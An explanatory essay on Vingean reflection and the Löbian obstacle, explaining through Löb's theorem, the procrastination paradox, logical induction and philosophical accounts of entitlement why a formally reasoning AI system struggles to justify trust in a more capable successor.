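In 1997 the chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia about AI, points out that if you could predict all of Deep Blue's moves, you could play at least as well by making them yourself. Deep Blue's programmers were much weaker players, so they couldn't foresee its moves. But another Arbital entry, *Vingean uncertainty*, says they still knew that it would try to win, and that the stronger they made it, the surer they could be that it would succeed.

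The principle is named after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares applied it to self-improving AI systems in work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to their abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2015), a system that could predict its successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. A less capable system therefore has to reason about its successor in general terms, which they call *Vingean reflection*.

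They concentrated on systems that do this by formal proof. They didn't expect real AI systems to act only on proofs, but they thought proof was the best available formal model of abstract reasoning. You can prove that the sum of any two even numbers is even without knowing which numbers anyone will add. Similarly, you might prove that all of a successor's actions will be safe without knowing which actions it will take.

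### Two theorems about proof

Let S be a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, which consists of the standard axioms for the whole numbers and the usual rules of logic. "S ⊢ φ" means that S proves the sentence φ, and "S ⊬ φ" means that it doesn't. Kurt Gödel showed how to number sentences and proofs, so that claims about what S proves can be written in S as claims about numbers. Let □ₛφ be the sentence of S that means "S proves φ".

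The theorems hold for any consistent system that contains enough arithmetic and whose axioms a computer could list:

- *Gödel's second incompleteness theorem* (1931). S doesn't prove that S is consistent. In symbols, S ⊬ ¬□ₛ(0 = 1).
- *Löb's theorem* (1955). S proves "if S proves φ, then φ" only if S proves φ anyway. In symbols, if S ⊢ □ₛφ → φ, then S ⊢ φ.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem. Since 0 = 1 is false, "S doesn't prove 0 = 1" is equivalent to "if S proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". If S proved this conditional, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1, and so be inconsistent.

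A system S is sound if the statement "if S proves φ, then φ" holds for every φ. Volker Halbach (2026, *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*) gives a short argument that no consistent system proves all these statements about itself. The argument uses a sentence γ that amounts to "S doesn't prove γ".

1. S proves that γ is equivalent to ¬□ₛγ. So S proves that if □ₛγ, then γ is false.
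2. Suppose S also proves its own soundness. Then S proves that if □ₛγ, then γ is true.
3. These two results rule out □ₛγ, so S proves ¬□ₛγ.
4. Since γ is equivalent to ¬□ₛγ, S proves γ.
5. Checking a proof is a calculation that S can reproduce, so S also proves □ₛγ. This contradicts step 3.

(Some deliberately weak systems of arithmetic do prove their own consistency, but even they don't prove that all their theorems are true.)

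### Why the older system can't approve the newer one

Suppose an AI system controls a dam, and opens a gate only when it has proved in a formal system S that doing so won't flood the town below. It is considering a successor that works the same way but proves things in a formal system T.

The older system can prove from the successor's design that if the successor opens a gate, then T proves that opening it is safe. To conclude that opening the gate is safe, the older system also needs the premise □ₜφ → φ, where φ states that the action is safe. By Vinge's principle, the older system doesn't know which actions the successor will take, so it needs this premise for every action the successor might take.

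If T is the same system as S, then by Löb's theorem S proves the premise only for actions that S already proves safe. So the problem arises even if the successor has the same axioms and just a faster computer. If T has all of S's axioms and some more, S still can't prove that T is sound. S can prove that T proves everything S does, so a proof that T is sound would let S prove its own soundness, which it can't do. Limiting the length of proofs doesn't solve the problem either, because a version of Löb's theorem holds for reasoners with limited time and memory.

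This is the *Löbian obstacle*. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff encountered it in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013) when they tried to model agents that approve successors much like themselves. They called such agents *tiling* because the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

The older system could avoid the obstacle by asking the successor for a proof before each action and checking it. But then the successor would always have to wait for a slower system before acting, and the older system would have to stay in use indefinitely.

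### Successors with weaker systems

A system can prove that a weaker one is sound. Let S₀ be Peano arithmetic, and let S₁ be S₀ with the extra axioms "if S₀ proves φ, then φ" for every φ. Build S₂ from S₁ in the same way, and so on. An agent that uses S₁₀ can approve a successor that uses S₉, which can approve one that uses S₈. The tenth successor uses S₀ and can't approve another. Each successor is meant to be an improvement, but it uses a weaker system than the agent that approved it. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* calls this loss of mathematical strength undesirable.

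Soundness proofs for real software also depend on assumptions they don't prove. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) used the proof assistant HOL4 to derive statements of the form "if φ is provable, then φ" for HOL4's own logic. They had to assume that an extremely large infinite set exists, which that logic can't prove. Similarly, the soundness proof for con-leche shows only that Lean's logic is sound if set theory is.

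Agents that completely trust equally strong successors can end up "proving" something false. Suppose an agent's only task is to make sure that somebody presses a button one day. Each morning it can press the button or leave the job to a successor that has the same task and uses the same system. The successor will act only on a proof that the button will get pressed. If the agent may assume that whatever its successor proves is true, it can prove that leaving the job to the successor will work. Every successor can reason the same way, so nobody ever presses the button, even though each agent has "proved" that somebody will. Researchers call this the *procrastination paradox*, and it shows that the obstacle to such trust is more than a technical nuisance.

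The descending series prevents this. An agent that starts with S₁₀ can put the job off at most ten times, because the agent that uses S₀ can't approve a successor and has to press the button itself. A series with no lowest member would not guarantee such a limit. Halbach describes an endlessly descending series of theories of truth. Together they prove only true statements of arithmetic, but they become inconsistent if you add that whatever they prove is true.

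### Trust in probabilities

Löb's theorem is about proof, and Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2013 that it doesn't carry over to probabilities. The same year, Paul Christiano and colleagues showed that a reasoner can consistently have almost perfect knowledge of its own probabilities. Whenever such a reasoner's probability for a sentence φ lies strictly between two numbers, the reasoner is certain that the probability lies between them.

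To see how this avoids a contradiction, let G be the sentence "my probability for G is less than 1". If the reasoner gave G a probability of 0.9, it would be certain that this probability was less than 1. It would then be certain of G, so its probability for G would be 1, not 0.9. The same argument rules out every other probability below 1, so the reasoner has to give G a probability of 1. It is therefore certain that its probability for G is less than 1, which is false. But for each number below 1, such as 0.999, it is also certain that its probability for G is higher than that number, so its mistake is smaller than any positive real number.

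A computer can't work out such probabilities, and agents that use them can still put off pressing the button for ever. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues later developed *logical induction*, a method that a computer could run, though much too slowly to be practical. A *logical inductor* gives probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them each day as it learns more theorems. It treats the probabilities as prices for bets and sets them so that no efficient betting strategy can win unlimited amounts while risking only a limited amount. For example, after running long enough, it will give a probability of about 10 per cent to the claim that some distant digit of π is 7 if it hasn't yet worked out that digit.

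*Logical Induction* (2016) proves that the inductor's estimates of its own current probabilities become almost exact, and that it comes to trust its future probabilities. For example, conditional on its probability for a sentence being above 90 per cent next year, its current probability for that sentence is at least about 90 per cent. This has the same form as Total Trust in an expert.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) compares a logical inductor's trust in its future beliefs with the principle "if I prove φ, then φ", and explains that the inductor can have only limited-precision access to those beliefs. Suppose it considers the sentence "next year I will give this sentence less than 50 per cent". With exact access, it could suppose that its future probability will be at least 50 per cent. The sentence would then be false, so the inductor should give it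 0 per cent on that supposition, but trusting its future self would require at least 50. With slightly blurred access, the inductor can't tell which side of 50 per cent its future probability will fall on, and the conflict disappears.

The inductor's trust in the system it learns theorems from is also limited. The inductor becomes nearly certain that proofs of any length it can calculate in advance will contain no contradiction. But the probability it assigns to the system never producing a contradiction stays below 1 in the long run, because the system doesn't prove its own consistency.

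All these guarantees are about the long run, and they don't say when the inductor's beliefs will become reliable. They also cover only a future self that follows the same method and has had longer to think. The inductor could learn to rely on a different program that kept making correct predictions, but that trust would be based on the program's track record.

### Agents that leave themselves alone

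In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that an agent trusts another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other. This definition does not mention proof. They ask when an agent would trust its own later self in this sense. Their agents follow *updateless decision theory*, which recommends the action you would have wanted to commit to in advance.

One of their easy results concerns an agent that chooses a complete plan at the start, in a setting where only its outward behaviour affects how well things go. Such an agent never has a reason to prefer modifying itself, because it could achieve the same outcome by planning to behave as the modified agent would. Demski and colleagues admit that this isn't very satisfying, because an agent that settles everything at the start never has to trust a later decision.

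A harder theorem covers an agent that decides as it goes along and knows only that its later choices will follow from the same decision rule. This respects Vinge's principle, but the theorem needs strong assumptions. One is that the agent's estimate of how good its later choice will be is at least as high as it would be if the agent already knew the choice. Demski and colleagues compare this assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and concede that it almost violates Vinge's principle.

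The agent in these theorems also judges its later choices by its present probabilities and goals. The theorems therefore explain why it would leave alone a later self that thinks as it does, but not why it should trust one with better judgment. The agent cannot learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was a good idea, because at any time it has seen only some of the consequences. Demski and colleagues hope that such theorems will one day help people decide when to trust AI systems, but they think that is a long way off.

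### Trusting a system you already use

Mathematicians believe that Peano arithmetic is sound, although it can't prove this itself. The usual argument is that its axioms are true and its rules lead only from truths to truths, so all its theorems are true. But this argument uses a notion of truth that Peano arithmetic can't define, along with assumptions about that notion. The argument therefore belongs to a stronger system, which also needs a reason to be trusted. However many times you repeat this step, you still rely on some system that you haven't proved sound from anything safer.

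Crispin Wright meant his account of entitlement for situations like this. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Wright calls a proposition a *cornerstone* for an area of thought if you couldn't rationally claim warrant for any belief in that area without having warrant for the proposition. His examples include the propositions that there is an external world and that nature has regularities. He holds that you can be entitled to accept a cornerstone without any evidence for it.

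He also explains why you can't get evidence for a cornerstone from the beliefs that depend on it. Seeing somebody kick a ball into a net is evidence of a goal only if you already have reason to think that a match is in progress, so you can't then use the goal as evidence that there is a match. In the same way, you can't show that Peano arithmetic is sound by proving theorems in it and counting each as a success, just as Roxanne couldn't show that her petrol gauge was reliable by checking it against its own readings.

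Wright thinks an entitlement gives you a right to *trust* a proposition but not to believe it, because belief has to answer to evidence. The logician Solomon Feferman used the same word in 1962, when he wrote that adding a soundness principle to a set of axioms expresses "a certain trust" in them. These additions are called *reflection principles*, and they have little to do with the Reflection Principle about experts' probabilities. Feferman thought that anyone who accepts a system ought to accept its reflection principles on essentially the same grounds, which is a bold claim because the principles usually can't be proved in the system. In *Reflection in the Mathematical Sciences*, Horsten thinks Feferman was basically right, and draws on Burge and Wright to argue that the warrant for these principles can be more a matter of entitlement than of justification.

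Accepting a system may commit you to less than this. Jeffrey Ketland pointed out that being willing to assert the theorems of S is different from believing that all of them are true. You can express that willingness as a rule that lets you assert φ once you have shown that S proves φ. This rule adds nothing to S, while the reflection principle "if S proves φ, then φ" makes it stronger. The older system at the dam would need only the rule to act on proofs as they came in, but it would need the reflection principle to hand over control.

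Walter Dean argues that someone can also rationally accept Peano arithmetic and nothing more. Such a person might accept only what follows from an intuitive grasp of the whole numbers, and regard soundness as involving further concepts, such as truth. Horsten finds Dean's objections inconclusive but agrees that a person who doesn't recognise those concepts may have no obligation to accept the principles.

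Halbach is more sceptical and suspects that implicit commitment "is a delusion". In his view, people who accept a system quickly adopt a theory of truth for it too, piece together an informal soundness proof, and then forget the extra assumptions they made. He also points out that people have made bad mistakes in setting up systems of logic, so we shouldn't take soundness for granted.

One of his examples shows that accepting a system doesn't always entitle you to trust it. The example adds to Peano arithmetic the axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. By Gödel's theorem, the new system is consistent if Peano arithmetic is. But because it contains Peano arithmetic, it also proves its own inconsistency. Anyone who accepted the system and also asserted that it was consistent would contradict themselves.

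Halbach seems right about how most people come to believe that arithmetic is sound. But the informal proof he describes relies on assumptions at least as strong as its conclusion, so we have to trust those assumptions instead. Wright's view is therefore attractive for whatever system we ultimately rely on, even if we don't need a separate entitlement for every system below it.

### A system nobody has used

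Whether such an entitlement extends to a stronger successor depends on what makes the successor stronger. Suppose it uses Peano arithmetic, like the older system, but finds proofs much faster. If you are entitled to trust that Peano arithmetic is sound, you are entitled to trust all of its theorems, including those whose proofs are too long for you to read. You then only need to know that the successor uses Peano arithmetic, which you could establish by studying its program.

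Suppose the successor has added the axiom that Peano arithmetic is sound. If you already trust that Peano arithmetic is sound, you can accept the new axiom too. You might then accept that the enlarged system is sound, and so on. But these steps aren't always safe. Halbach starts from a reasonable-looking theory of truth that proves nothing new about numbers, and repeatedly adds the claim that everything proved so far is true. After any finite number of steps, the theory still proves only true statements about numbers. But if you combine all these theories and add the claim once more, you get a contradiction.

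A successor might also adopt a new axiom, such as one about extremely large infinite sets. Horsten notes that mathematicians don't generally regard such axioms as warranted. His account is about theories that people already accept, and you have never accepted this one. Wright's cornerstones don't help either, because you can pursue all your other inquiries without assuming the axiom. Making it your project to rely on the successor wouldn't entitle you to assume that its system is sound, even though the project presupposes this. Otherwise, you could become entitled to trust an astrologer by deciding to consult one. So you need some reason to accept the new axiom, perhaps that it leads to results people have confirmed in other ways, and such a reason is at least partly inductive.

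If the Riemann hypothesis were false, a calculation would refute it. To accept the successor's proof of any claim like this, you need to trust only that its system is consistent. Suppose the successor models the dam on a computer and proves that a certain plan never floods the town in the simulation. If its system is consistent, this is true of the simulation, because the calculation would show any flood. But a consistent system can also prove that something will eventually happen when it never will. The system with the false axiom about Peano arithmetic proves that a long enough search will find a contradiction, even though there is none. So if the successor proves that the water will eventually go down, you also need to trust that its new axioms don't lead to false claims of this kind.
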